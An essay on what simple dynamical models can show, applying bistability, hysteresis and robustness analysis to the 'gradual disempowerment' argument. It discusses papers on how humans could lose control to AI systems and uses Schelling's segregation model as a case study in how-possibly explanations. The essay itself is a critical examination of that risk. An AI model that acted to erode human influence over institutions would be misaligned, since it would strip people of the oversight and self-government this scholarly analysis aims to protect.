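# What simple dynamical models can show about AI and the future of society

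## The claim about AI and society, and how a small dynamical model works

A dynamical model is a set of rules, usually equations, for how some quantity changes over time. Physicists write such models for pendulums, ecologists for fish stocks, and epidemiologists for infections. Many are toy models, in which the modeler leaves out most of the real system to see how the remaining parts interact. By 2026 several researchers had written toy models of how people's influence over the economy, the state and culture changes as AI systems take over people's work.

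Most of these models stem from a worry called gradual disempowerment, the claim that humans will slowly lose influence as AI replaces them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Position*, which circulated from January 2025 and appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The conference classed it as a "position paper", its label for a paper that argues for a view.

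### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Older accounts of AI catastrophe mostly involve a sudden loss of control, in which AI systems outmaneuver people or turn on them together. Kulveit and colleagues argue that small improvements in AI could lead to catastrophe even without a jump in capability or a coordinated grab for power.

1. Economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they could not thrive without human participation.
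2. AI offers a more competitive substitute for people in almost every role, from labor and decision-making to art and companionship.
3. Decision-makers at all levels therefore come under pressure to involve fewer people, and those who give in to the pressure eventually displace those who resist it.
4. An institution that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them. A state that lives on taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to keep its citizens represented.
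5. Influence lost in one sphere weakens people in the others. Companies that gain by replacing workers spend part of the gain on shaping policy and public opinion, and the friendlier policy brings them further gains.
6. The loss becomes effectively irreversible, and since human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources, it could end in extinction or something close to it.

The word "only" at the start matters a lot. States already pay pensions to people whose work they will never need again, which suggests that need is not the only reason states support people. But pensioners vote and have children who work, so the example is weaker evidence against the claim than it first seems. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to weaken explicit means of control, such as voting and consumer choice, along with the quieter influence people have because institutions rely on them.

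Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to stop this even if they noticed it. Citizens could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but the companies opposing them would lobby the same state, with more money each year. AI could also give governments unprecedented influence over culture and behavior, which would make it harder for citizens to organize.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the feedback in this scenario always makes matters worse and that society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The first objection is slightly overstated, because the scenario starts from a feedback that protects people (a state that ruins its taxpayers ruins itself), and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI switches it off. But they do leave out resistance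 that grows as the losses grow. Jedlička expects people to mobilize and push back when they feel their freedom shrinking, and he cites the history of technology in support, though he calls his historical analogies "mainly heuristic". He has found a gap in the argument, but neither side has shown whether the resistance would be strong enough to matter.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a tighter loop, with culture as the "entry point" of a "disempowerment spiral". A distorted culture distorts politics, bad politics produces bad economic regulation, and bad regulation speeds up AI adoption, which distorts culture further. The paper's evidence is that recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work, from 2014, for this strong claim.

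The abstract and plain-language summary of *Position* make this argument entirely in words, with no equations, variables or parameters, although some machine-made summaries attribute equations to Kulveit and colleagues. A position paper doesn't need equations, but without them some of the argument's most important words are imprecise. Those words describe how a process changes over time, and they become exact only when someone writes down the rule for that change.

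The word "feedback" can describe a loss that levels off or one that keeps growing. If people lose one point of cultural influence, the effects on politics and the economy might make them lose another half a point, then a quarter, then an eighth, so that the total loss approaches two points. If the first round instead leads to a further loss of 1.1 points, each loss is larger than the one before, and nothing in the loop stops the growth. Both cases are "mutually reinforcing", so a reader can't tell from that phrase alone which one the author means.

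"Tipping" and "irreversible" are also ambiguous. A tipping point might be a level of influence below which people cannot recover, or a level of AI capability above which they cannot keep their influence. "Irreversible" might mean impossible to undo, or possible to undo only through sacrifices nobody will make. One short equation can separate these meanings.

### One equation

Let x be the share of influence over some institution that people hold, with AI systems holding the rest, so that x lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that it changes like this:

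dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.4)

The left side is the speed at which x changes, so x rises when that speed is positive and falls when it is negative. The model's state variable is x, meaning that x changes as the model runs. The 0.4 is a parameter, which the modeler sets beforehand and holds fixed. Multiplying these three factors, rather than combining them some other way, is a choice of functional form. Nobody has measured any such law, and the 0.4 is made up.

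The right side equals zero when x is 0, 0.4 or 1. These values are the model's fixed points, where x does not change. Between 0 and 0.4, the last factor is negative, so x falls. Between 0.4 and 1, all three factors are positive, so x rises. If x starts at 0.39, it therefore approaches 0, and if it starts at 0.41, it approaches 1.

The fall is slow at first. From 0.39, x takes about 3 units of time to lose its first hundredth, about 10 to reach 0.30, and about 24 to reach 0.01. The equation does not set the length of a unit, which could be a month or a decade. Someone who watched only the first few units would see almost no change, and from a start at 0.41 they would see x rise by almost exactly the same small amount.

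An attractor is a state toward which the model moves from a range of starting points. Here 0 and 1 are attractors, but the fixed point at 0.4 is not, because after even the smallest disturbance x moves away from it and does not return. A model with two attractors at the same parameter values is bistable, and its starting point determines which one it approaches. The threshold is the value that separates the two sets of starting points, here 0.4.

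*Applied Dynamical Systems*, a text on the University of Pennsylvania's mathematics site, describes a pendulum swinging near two magnets. The exact equation of its motion would be messy and probably unsolvable, yet anyone can see that the pendulum will come to rest at one magnet or the other and that a small tap will not dislodge it. Toy models are at their best in cases like this, where a modeler can get the long-run behavior right while knowing very little about the details.

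We can replace the number 0.4 with a parameter, a, and let it vary. Raising a from 0.4 to 0.6 only shifts the threshold. If a rises past 1, the threshold meets the fixed point at 1, which then stops being an attractor, and every start below 1 slides to 0. A change in the number or stability of the fixed points as a parameter passes some value is called a bifurcation. Modelers also use the word "threshold" for that parameter value, here a = 1.

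The system can therefore tip in two ways. A shock can push x below 0.4 while the parameter stays fixed, or the parameter can rise slowly until the good outcome no longer exists. A government worried about a shock would want reserves and emergency powers. If it were worried about the rising parameter, it would want to slow whatever was driving the rise, and reserves would only buy time.

Suppose people start with nearly all the influence, x = 0.99, and progress in AI pushes a from 0.4 up to 1.2. Then x falls, reaching 0.4 after about 16 units of time. If somebody brings a back to 0.4 before that moment, x climbs back toward 1, but if they do it later, x keeps falling. This is called hysteresis. The course text *Ordinary differential equations* describes the same effect, in which a parameter returns to its old value but the equilibrium does not. Recovery is still possible here, but a has to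 be cut further than prevention would have required. Once x is down to 0.05, for example, somebody has to push a below 0.05 before x will rise.

At exactly x = 0 even that fails. The factor x makes the whole right side zero whatever a may be, so the equation never allows the model to leave. That is an absorbing state. The distinction from hysteresis can seem fussy, but the practical difference is large. With hysteresis a big enough effort brings people's influence back, and from an absorbing state no value of the parameter does. (A start above 0 only ever gets closer and closer to 0, so in this model somebody could always still act, at least on paper.)

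These terms also apply to larger models, such as one with separate variables for economic and political influence, though the algebra is harder.

### What one more term does

The equation leaves out anything that returns influence to people regardless of how little they have left. Courts might do this, or compulsory training, or the kind of mobilization that Jedlička has in mind. The simplest way to include it is a term r(1 − x), which hands back a fixed fraction r of whatever people have lost in each unit of time:

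dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.4) + r(1 − x)

With r = 0.03 the model still has two attractors, but the lower one moves from 0 to 0.1, the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.3, and 0 is no longer an absorbing state. As r rises further, the lower attractor and the threshold move toward each other, and they meet at 0.2 when r = 0.04. When r exceeds 0.04, both vanish and every starting point leads to 1. (The right side factors into (1 − x)(x² − 0.4x + r), and the quadratic has no real roots once r exceeds 0.04.) Hysteresis can even work in people's favor here. If somebody raises r to 0.05 long enough to lift x from 0.1 past 0.3, x will keep rising even after r falls back to 0.03.

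So the collapse in the original equation depended on leaving out a fairly small term. Whether to include it is a question about courts, unions, schools and voters that the mathematics can't settle. A modeler who leaves it out is making an assumption about them, perhaps without noticing.

This has happened in the literature on AI. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, turned part of the argument into equations. The main variable, C, is the capacity of human institutions to contest and change what advanced AI systems recommend. Each year the model multiplies C by

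1 − 0.08·D − 0.09·u

where D is the share of decisions that institutions hand to AI without human deliberation, and u equals 1 in a year when human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Institutions delegate more as their capacity shrinks, which closes the loop. Sahoo reports that the system is bistable: with high initial capacity people can keep delegation in check, and with low initial capacity the system ends in complete delegation.

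But that multiplier can never exceed 1, so capacity can fall or, in a year with no delegation and no disuse, stay the same, but never rise. A high level of capacity is therefore not an attractor, because nothing in the equation repairs even a small loss. As long as institutions delegate some fixed minimum of decisions, capacity approaches 0 from every starting point. Sahoo also reports that a full set of reforms, including protected budgets for institutions with long horizons, produces a recovery, but the capacity equation as printed cannot produce one.

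Sahoo's check on the result has the same weakness. Sahoo varies the two rates from 0.03 to 0.15 and from 0.02 to 0.15, and capacity passes the point of no return after 40 to 50 years in the slowest case, 15 to 20 in the middle one and 8 to 12 in the fastest. Sahoo takes the collapse in every case as a sign of robustness, but no positive values of the two rates could make capacity rise, so the test could only change when the collapse happens.

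Sahoo bases the rates on studies of how quickly organizations lose skills when they outsource work or stop practicing it, which are relevant to the speed of decline. But the collapse depends on whether organizations can rebuild those skills, and for that Sahoo relies on the US federal budget. By his classification, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. Falling spending is only an indirect sign of lost capacity, and one country's budget from before the AI systems in question arrived is weak evidence for a general law. The figures are also inconsistent. Sahoo gives prevention as about 86% of all federal spending before the crisis, which would make the whole federal budget about $174 billion, when it was actually trillions.

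The collapse in Sahoo's model looks like a built-in result, meaning one that rests on an assumption no better supported than the result itself. The claim of gradual disempowerment could still be true, and the model may still be useful, because a model can show how something could happen without showing that it will. Philosophers of science call this a how-possibly explanation.

The pendulum's magnets are visible before anyone writes its equations, but nobody yet knows what state a society with many capable AI systems would settle into, or whether there is more than one such state. If someone writes similar equations for AI and society and the model collapses, what has that person learned about the world?

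## Schelling's model of segregation: showing how something could happen

Social scientists were arguing about this question long before anyone wrote equations about AI, and one of their stock examples is a model that anyone can run with coins on a sheet of paper. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fairly tolerant people could produce a sharply divided city that none of them wanted. He scattered two kinds of counters over a board, then moved them by hand according to a rule until it required no more moves. The model has no equations, but it is still a dynamical model, whose state is the position of every counter.

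### The board and the line

Schelling placed 138 counters at random on a board with 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Each counter stands for a person in one of two groups of about equal size. A person's neighbors are whoever occupies the eight surrounding squares, and a person is content if at least half of their neighbors belong to their own group. Anyone who is not content moves to the nearest empty square where they would be content. Each move changes both the neighborhood the person leaves and the one they enter, so someone who was content may now want to move. Schelling kept going until everyone was content.

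At the start, about half of the average person's neighbors were from their own group (46% for one group, 53% for the other). But the random scatter was uneven, so 43 of the 138 people were discontented. By the end of one run, between four-fifths and five-sixths of the average person's neighbors were from their own group, and the number of people with no neighbor from the other group had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling worked through the same starting board in a different order, about two-thirds of people ended up with no neighbor from the other group.

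The process is easier to see on a line. Suppose twelve people, six As and six Bs, stand in a row. Each looks at the two people on either side and wants at least half of them to share their letter. People near an end have fewer neighbors but still want at least half to match. Going from left to right, each dissatisfied person moves to the nearest gap where they would be satisfied. The table numbers people by their starting position.

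| Who moves | The line afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A A B A B A A B B A B B |
| Person 3, right past three people | A A A B A B A B B A B B |
| Person 5, right past two | A A A A B B A B B A B B |
| Person 7, left past two | A A A A A B B B B A B B |
| Person 10, left past four | A A A A A A B B B B B B |

Person 8 was also discontented at the start, but the others' moves fixed that before Person 8's turn came. After four moves everyone is content, and the line has split into one block of A's and one block of B's. The share of neighbors with the same letter has risen from 38% to 86%. A far more mixed line, A A A B B B A A A B B B, would also have satisfied everyone, with a share of 57%. But people who move one at a time, each looking only at their own surroundings, have no particular reason to arrive at that arrangement.

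Schelling's own line had 70 people, each of whom cared about the four neighbors on either side. At first, 26 were discontented. After two rounds of moves, the line had six solid clusters, 81.5% of neighbors were from the same group, and 30 people had no neighbors from the other group.

The segregation comes from a side effect of moving that the movers don't take into account. When an A leaves a stretch of mostly Bs, any As still there have one fewer A around them, which can make one of them discontented. The As at the destination have one more A around them, which gives them more reason to stay.

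The amount of segregation in Schelling's model depends heavily on how many of their neighbors people want to be like themselves. When they wanted about a third, like neighbors outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1, and Schelling called the segregation "slight". When they wanted half, the ratio was more than 4 to 1. Retellings often say that people want one-third and end up in separate clusters, as the philosopher Ylwa Sjölin Wirling does in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* In later computer versions with somewhat different rules, segregation does jump when people want about one-third, but on Schelling's own board they had to want slightly more.

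Schelling also tried people who want three neighbors like themselves and don't care whether the other squares around them are empty or hold members of the other group. A little over 75% of neighbors still ended up alike, though this demand sounds even milder. With so many empty squares, three neighbors are often more than half of the ones a person has.

### Possible explanations and actual ones

Schelling did not claim that American cities had become segregated this way. He deliberately left out organized discrimination and the economic sorting of rich from poor, and he allowed that both might matter more than his own subject, which he wrote "might be put in third place".

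The idea of a how-possibly explanation goes back to William Dray's 1957 work on explanation in history. *Models and Explanation* (Bokulich 2017) recounts that Dray contrasted explanations of why something necessarily happened with explanations of how it could have happened. A how-possibly explanation shows that an event "need not have caused surprise". If people wonder how a burglar got into a locked house, it helps to learn that the last tenant never returned the key, even if nobody knows yet whether the burglar used it. Dray considered this a complete answer to the question asked. A how-actually explanation answers the further question of what actually caused the event.

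Philosophers have since disagreed about what separates how-possibly from how-actually explanations. Robert Brandon, who works on evolutionary biology, thinks the difference is evidence. In his view, a how-possibly explanation rests on conjectured conditions and gradually becomes a how-actually explanation as researchers confirm them. Carl Craver also requires a model to describe the mechanism's parts and workings correctly before it explains anything.

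Bokulich argues that a model can explain a pattern without being detailed, as long as its mechanism is the one operating in nature. Her example is tiger bush, the striped vegetation of some semi-arid regions such as southwest Niger, which scientists have explained with more than one kind of idealized model. The more abstractly scientists describe the mechanism, the easier it is to establish that it is at work, and the finer details often remain guesses. In Schelling's case, it would be much easier to confirm that people sort themselves partly by who their neighbors are than that they move when fewer than half their neighbors are like them.

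*How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (Verreault-Julien, 2018) distinguishes possible from actual explanations by what they claim. In Schelling's case, a possible explanation claims that mild preferences could cause segregation, and an actual explanation claims that they do. Either claim can be true or false, and a model is only evidence for one or the other. This seems the most useful account for toy models, because a possible explanation can remain true even when the actual explanation is different. A city could be prone to Schelling's process, for example, and still be segregated entirely because of laws that kept people apart. More evidence about that city would show that mild preferences did not cause its segregation, but it would still be true that they could have.

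### Credible worlds and claims of necessity

The economist Robert Sugden argues that a grid of counters can tell us what is possible in a city because "we see Schelling's checkerboard cities as possible cities". Sjölin Wirling quotes this view and then argues against it. Sugden compares a model's credibility to that of a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but behave as people might. Till Grüne-Yanoff, a philosopher of economics, adds that the imagined world has to be coherent and detailed enough, and that what happens in it has to be plausible given where it starts. He says readers judge this by "empathy, understanding, and intuition".

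Grüne-Yanoff also gave the best account of what people learned from the checkerboard. Some had supposed that segregation necessarily results from racist preferences. One possible counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and Schelling supplied one. The model's crudeness hardly matters for this purpose, because a counterexample doesn't have to resemble Chicago or any other real place.

A toy model of AI and society could also challenge claims that something can happen in only one way or for only one reason. If someone believes that people can lose control to AI only through a sudden takeover, a credible model of slow loss would count against that belief. Kulveit and colleagues make a claim of this kind too, that institutions have served people only because they needed them. A credible model in which institutions go on serving people they no longer need would count against it.

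This argument depends on models being credible, but Sjölin Wirling argues that nobody has shown credibility to be a guide to possibility. A novel can be credible and still describe things that can't happen. Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, is coherent even if foreseeing the future is impossible. Early science fiction relied on the ether, a medium that physicists once thought filled space, and readers who didn't know better had no reason to doubt it. If models are credible in the way that novels are, some credible models may describe impossible worlds.

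She considers two possible defenses. The first is that credibility in models is different from credibility in novels, but then the comparison no longer explains what credibility in models is or why people are any good at recognizing it. The second is that credibility counts only when the judge has the right background knowledge. This is more promising, but the defender then has to specify that knowledge. Knowing the laws of nature is not enough, because nobody doubted that segregation without strong prejudice was compatible with physics, and the social sciences have few laws of their own to use instead.

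This is a good objection to relying on credibility alone. It is weaker against Schelling's model, because much of the relevant knowledge about cities comes from ordinary experience. Everyone knows that people notice their neighbors, move house, and rarely coordinate with strangers when they do. Nobody has comparable experience of a society largely run by AI systems, so a reader who finds a model of such a society credible may be relying on what they have read in novels.

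Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien worry that if the standard for how-possibly explanations is too lax, anything will count as one. A capable modeler can find assumptions that lead to almost any outcome, and can then correctly call that outcome possible in some sense. The two propose that modelers specify which sense they mean.

Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is objectively possible if the world allows it, whatever anyone knows. Suppose a mathematician has not checked whether some large number is prime. For all she knows, the number could be prime or not prime, but only one of these is objectively possible. Now suppose a coin has landed heads. Everyone who saw it knows that it did not land tails, but landing tails was objectively possible.

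The difference matters because the less people know about a subject, the more explanations of it are epistemically possible. A new possible explanation is a reason to investigate, and perhaps to take precautions if the outcome would be terrible, but it can't refute a claim of necessity. Suppose mild preferences could produce segregation only in the sense that nothing we know rules it out. Then someone who insists that segregation takes strong prejudice hasn't proved it, but might still be right. To refute that claim, we would have to show that Schelling's process is possible in the world.

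### The cutoff and the error in the code

So it matters whether real people could behave at all like the people in Schelling's model. His rule has a sharp cutoff, so a person with 45% like neighbors is as unhappy as one with 5%, and a person with 55% is as happy as one with 100%. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006), the sociologists Bruch and Mare suspected that this cutoff was producing the segregation, which would mean the result was built into the model.

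Bruch and Mare simulated a city of 250,000 dwellings, 15% of them vacant, with two groups of equal size. At each step the program picked one person at random, who compared their present home with every vacancy and chose among them partly by chance, with homes in better-liked neighborhoods more likely to be chosen. The program repeated this step a million times for each of several preferences. Bruch and Mare measured segregation with the index of dissimilarity, the share of one group that would have to move for every district to have the same mix. The index runs from 0 to 1, and the city started at 0. When preferences had a cutoff, the city became highly segregated. When preferences were smooth, so that every additional like neighbor made a place slightly more attractive, the index leveled off at about 0.1.

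Surveys seemed to favor the smooth version. In Detroit in 1976, interviewers showed people drawings of fifteen-house neighborhoods with different mixes of Black and white residents and asked which they would move into. Among white respondents, 71% would move into a neighborhood that was 7% Black, half into one that was 21% Black, 26% into one that was 36% Black, and 16% into one that was 57% Black. The share fell steadily, with no sharp drop, and in 1992 it fell less steeply. Bruch and Mare concluded that preferences about race alone probably could not account for the segregation of American cities. The survey evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because people with sharp cutoffs at different places also produce a smooth average.

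The paper won three prizes, but van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy later could not reproduce its result (*Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, 2008). They wrote the program twice, in different languages and with different programmers, and both times found that smooth preferences also segregated the city unless people chose homes largely by chance.

The key parameter was β (beta), which sets how strongly people's preferences weigh against chance. At β = 0 people choose at random, and at very high values they almost never pick a neighborhood they like less. Bruch and Mare had called their allowance for chance a "minor variation" on Schelling, but they had set β to 1. At that value, if half the vacancies are on each side of the cutoff, a person picks the wrong side 27% of the time, compared with 50% by pure chance.

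Van de Rijt and colleagues checked their result on a version small enough to solve with algebra. Two groups share two neighborhoods, and m is the share of one group that lives in the first neighborhood, with the other group as its mirror image. In each round everybody chooses again, so that

m(next) = e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(β(1 − m)))

At m = 0.5 both neighborhoods are equally mixed and nothing changes. If m is slightly off 0.5, each round multiplies the difference by about β/2. With β = 1 the difference halves each round and the neighborhoods become mixed again. With β = 3 it grows by half each round at first, and m settles at about 0.93 or 0.07, which is nearly complete segregation. The model has a bifurcation at β = 2, where full mixing stops being an attractor and two segregated states replace it.

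In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), Bruch and Mare replied that they had found an error in their own code. With the error corrected, smooth preferences do segregate the city when β is high enough, and so do the preferences that people in Detroit had reported. Bruch and Mare accepted that realistic preferences can lead to high segregation.

Bruch and Mare still held that the shape of the preference matters. Below a β of about 5, the cutoff produces more segregation than the smooth preference, because under a smooth preference a few chance moves make a place more attractive to the next newcomer, and the effect accumulates. Above 5, both preferences lead to high segregation. Van de Rijt and colleagues had reported that the smooth preference then leads to more segregation than the cutoff, but Bruch and Mare ran the simulation for longer and found that it only reaches high segregation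 sooner.

The two sides also disagreed about people who like diversity. Van de Rijt and colleagues simulated people who prefer an even mix but would rather be in a large majority than a small minority. These people also segregated, provided they cared about small differences and rarely chose by chance. Bruch and Mare answered that only an exact half-and-half neighborhood fully satisfied anyone there, so a single newcomer upset it. Black respondents in Detroit, by contrast, were content with a wide range of mixed neighborhoods. The index stayed near 0.1 when Bruch and Mare gave both groups those preferences, but became very high when they gave both groups the white respondents' preferences.

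Schelling's result survived this check of its assumptions, known as robustness analysis, better than Bruch and Mare first thought, but it depends on conditions he did not state. Preferences must be strong relative to chance, and the result fails if both groups are comfortable across a broad range of mixtures. It is a little alarming that the error passed peer review and came out only once others rebuilt the program and the original researchers prepared their code for release. American Scientist (2013) reported that researchers had simulated dozens of variants of the model but for years could prove very little about it. Errors in a simulation are hard to spot when nobody can solve the model.

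### What would make it the actual explanation

None of this shows that any real city became segregated in Schelling's way. Bruch and Mare report that one fact behind his thinking was that every mixed neighborhood in Chicago in 1940 had become entirely nonwhite ten years later. White residents leaving as the mix changed would explain this, but so would estate agents and lenders steering people apart, or white families leaving mostly for better houses. Schelling warned that people's motives usually can't be inferred from the overall pattern. Strong prejudice and mild preference can produce the same segregated map, so the map is not evidence for one over the other.

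Better evidence would come from following individual households to see who moves, when and where to, and whether people leave as the mix around them changes even when rents, schools and incomes stay the same. The same data would give an estimate of β, which the result depends on. Bruch and Mare mention that their work on actual moves, some of it in Los Angeles County, reached conclusions similar to those from surveys. That supports the preference part of the mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of a city's segregation the preference accounts for.

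To judge whether preferences are the main cause of segregation, a study has to include the rival causes too. *Price and Prejudice* (Dorn, 2008) points out that Schelling's tipping model ignores house prices and people's expectations about where a neighborhood is heading. Either could speed up the process or stop it. If departures push prices down, for instance, some people will stay or move in because housing is cheaper. The most useful study would compare places or periods with similar preferences but different amounts of discrimination by landlords, lenders and governments. Preferences would look like the main cause if segregation were about the same in both, but not if it existed only where discrimination was heavy.

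*The Schelling Model* (2012), a short online note, calls the model "extremely beautiful" but says it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how racial segregation in America began. That may well be right, but Schelling's mechanism could still help explain why segregation lasts, even in a city where it had no part in starting it. Schelling suggested that economic differences might separate people at first, that people might then become more conscious of color, and that their choices could keep them apart after the economic differences had gone. To test for this kind of hysteresis, researchers would need records from before and after the original cause disappeared.

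## One model of economic and political influence in three versions

Bruch and Mare disagreed with van de Rijt and colleagues about the shape of one curve, which describes how much more people like a neighborhood as more of their own group live there. A model of AI and society needs similar curves, but nobody has surveys to base them on. A model small enough to solve by hand can show how much the results depend on the curves we choose. The model below is an invented illustration, not a forecast, and none of its numbers come from data.

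Let E be people's share of influence over the economy and P their share of influence over the state. Both lie between 0 and 1, with AI systems holding the rest. AI erodes both shares at a rate a, meaning that in each unit of time people lose a fraction a of whatever they have. But influence in one sphere also helps people rebuild it in the other. Voters can make companies give workers a say, and people with wages and savings can fund parties or go on strike. So

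dE/dt = P(1 − E) − aE

People can regain only the economic influence they have lost, 1 − E, and they regain it at rate P. The term aE is the erosion of that influence. Political influence follows the same equation with E and P swapped, dP/dt = E(1 − P) − aP.

The speed of rebuilding could plausibly have at least three shapes.

| Version | Speed at which E rebuilds | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
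| 1, proportional | P | Half as much political influence rebuilds the economic kind half as fast |
| 2, critical mass | P² | A little influence achieves almost nothing by itself |
| 3, floor | 0.02 + P² | As in version 2, plus a small source that needs no prior influence, such as courts that enforce entrenched rights |

Squaring P slows rebuilding most when people have little influence left. It halves the speed at P = 0.5 and cuts it to a tenth at P = 0.1. The floor restores 2% of the influence people lack in each unit of time, even if they have none.

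### Where influence settles

E and P are equal at any resting point. In every version, setting dE/dt to zero gives E = f(P), where f is an increasing function, and the mirror equation gives P = f(E). If one were larger, say E > P, then f(E) > f(P), which means P > E, a contradiction. The resting points can therefore be found by writing x for both and looking for values where x stops changing.

In the proportional version, x changes at a rate of x(1 − x) − ax, which equals x(1 − a − x), so it stops changing when x is 0 or 1 − a. At a = 0.16 people end up with 0.84 of the influence, and at a = 0.30 with 0.70. As long as a is below 1, zero is a resting point but not an attractor, because a tiny amount of influence grows at a rate of about 1 − a.

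In the critical-mass version the speed is x²(1 − x) − ax, or x times [x(1 − x) − a]. Apart from 0, the resting points are where x(1 − x) = a, so that

x = (1 ± √(1 − 4a)) / 2

At a = 0.16 the square root is 0.6, which gives 0.80 and 0.20. The higher value is an attractor and the lower one is the threshold. Any start below the threshold falls to 0, which is now also an attractor. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 0.25, the upper state disappears once a passes 0.25, and at a = 0.30 people lose everything wherever they start.

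With the floor, the resting points are the solutions of the cubic equation (0.02 + x²)(1 − x) = ax. Solving it numerically gives only one solution at a = 0.16, x = 0.81, and only one at a = 0.30, x = 0.08.

Suppose people start in the high state at a = 0.16, progress in AI raises a to 0.30 for a long time, and somebody then lowers it back to 0.16.

| Version | a = 0.16 | a = 0.30 | a back at 0.16 |
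|---|---|---|---|
| 1, proportional | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 2, critical mass | 0.80 | 0 | stays near 0 |
| 3, floor | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

The same temporary shock is a mild setback in version 1, a permanent catastrophe in version 2, and a terrible but recoverable period in version 3. But the versions are nearly identical in the first column, and at a = 0.05 all three round to 0.95. Even someone in the early years of AI who could measure people's influence to within a few points could not tell which version applied.

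The speed of recovery from a small setback would be a better clue to which version applies than the level of influence. At a = 0.24, influence recovers half of a small setback in 0.9 units of time in the proportional version, about 3.2 in the version with a floor, and 5.8 in the critical-mass version, where recovery is slow because the upper state is about to vanish. Recovery time would therefore help much more to rule out the proportional version than to tell the other two apart.

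### Tipping without irreversibility

In the critical-mass version, whether people recover depends on how long a stays high. After a jumps to 0.30, x takes about 18 units of time to fall from 0.80 to the threshold at 0.20. People recover if a returns to 0.16 before then, but not after.

The threshold of 0.20 applies when the two shares are equal. When they differ, strength in one sphere can make up for weakness in the other. For example, people who start with 0.15 of the influence over the economy and 0.30 over the state recover in both at a = 0.16. Depending on people's starting shares and the size of a, the connection between the spheres can reduce their influence in both, as in the argument for gradual disempowerment, or increase it in both.

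At a = 0.16, any floor above about 0.008 removes the low state, so influence always recovers. In each unit of time, a floor of 0.008 returns 0.8% of the influence people lack, while AI takes away 16% of the influence they hold.

But the model can still tip with a floor. With a floor of 0.02, it has two attractors when a is between about 0.24 and 0.27. If a rises slowly past that range, influence drops from about 0.45 to 0.10 without any further push. Influence jumps back up, to about 0.65, only after a falls below about 0.24. This is a manageable form of hysteresis. Only a floor above 1/27, or about 0.037, prevents tipping at every value of a. So an argument that a society can tip doesn't establish that the change would be permanent.

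### Levins and robust theorems

In all three versions, people's influence falls as a rises. The versions differ in whether it falls suddenly and whether it comes back. Modelers in biology also separate results that hold across models from those that don't, a practice that goes back to Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966).

Levins pointed out that a faithful model of several evolving species might need 100 equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure. Even if someone could solve the equations, no one could make sense of the answer. Modelers therefore have to sacrifice generality, realism or precision. Levins preferred to give up precision, for instance by assuming only that a curve rises or bends upward, without choosing a formula for it.

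That still leaves artificial assumptions, and it is often hard to tell whether a result comes from them. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models gave similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem.

His example was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. One of his models has two distinct environments, and another has a continuous range, with a fixed amount of fitness to spread across it. Both leave out genetics and show only what would be best for the population, so he added a third model, of inheritance, with one gene in two variants. All three support the claim.

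Levins also gave an example of a result that fails. In the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, K is the number of animals the environment can support and r is how fast they multiply. The equation implies that populations with a higher r have lower average numbers. But if predators from outside take a fixed fraction p, which adds a term −px, the result can reverse. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which is higher when r is higher. Levins called the theorem "fragile" and compared this kind of mistake to examining a map under a microscope and seeing the fibers of the paper instead of the country.

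Permanent loss in the critical-mass version is fragile in this way, since a constant of 0.02 removes it. Levins's habit of avoiding formulas also shows what the disagreement is about. Without a floor, people with almost no influence left can recover only if rebuilding starts out faster than erosion. Rebuilding starts at a rate of 1 in the proportional version, well above a, and at 0 in the critical-mass version, below any positive a.

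Groups without a vote have sometimes won one, so influence over the state can grow from very little. But many of those groups had labor that employers and armies needed, which gave them the kind of influence AI is supposed to take away. Historians could look for more relevant cases, in which groups regained influence when nobody needed their labor, but there may not be many.

### Three ways for a result to survive

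*The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it holds for different parameter values, structural robustness if it holds when the causal structure of the model changes, and representational robustness if it holds in a different kind of model. The paper's example is the principle that a poison which kills both predators and prey increases the number of prey relative to predators. This principle holds in the usual predator-prey equations and in simulations that follow individual animals.

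In the critical-mass version, permanent loss is quite robust to parameter changes, since zero is an attractor for every positive a. A researcher who tried a hundred positive values would find the collapse state every time and might feel confident in the result. But the result is not structurally robust, because adding just one new source of influence, as version 3 does, removes it.

To test representational robustness, we could replace the shares with seats that control an economy and a state. People or AI systems hold each seat, and seats change hands at random, with the chances given by version 1. If people happen to lose every seat, they never get one back, since their rebuilding speed is then exactly zero. This could happen fairly soon with five seats, but with hundreds it would take so long that it hardly matters. So the reassuring result in version 1 depends partly on treating influence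 as something people can hold in arbitrarily small amounts. With a floor, people could always win a seat back.

### An equilibrium that Sahoo asserts

The March 2026 paper on policy myopia, the tendency of governments to chase visible crises, claims an equilibrium in which institutions rationally leave people out. Sahoo's appendix contains two equations. The one for human capacity C, which the opening section examined, has no term that lets C rise. The other gives the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI:

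D = f(S, 1/C)

S measures how strongly AI systems amplify attention-grabbing issues. Sahoo requires f to increase as S rises and as capacity shrinks, but never chooses a formula for f. Without one, nobody can solve for the resting points. In the appendix, Sahoo promises a "closed-form characterization of equilibria" but only states that the system "exhibits bistability".

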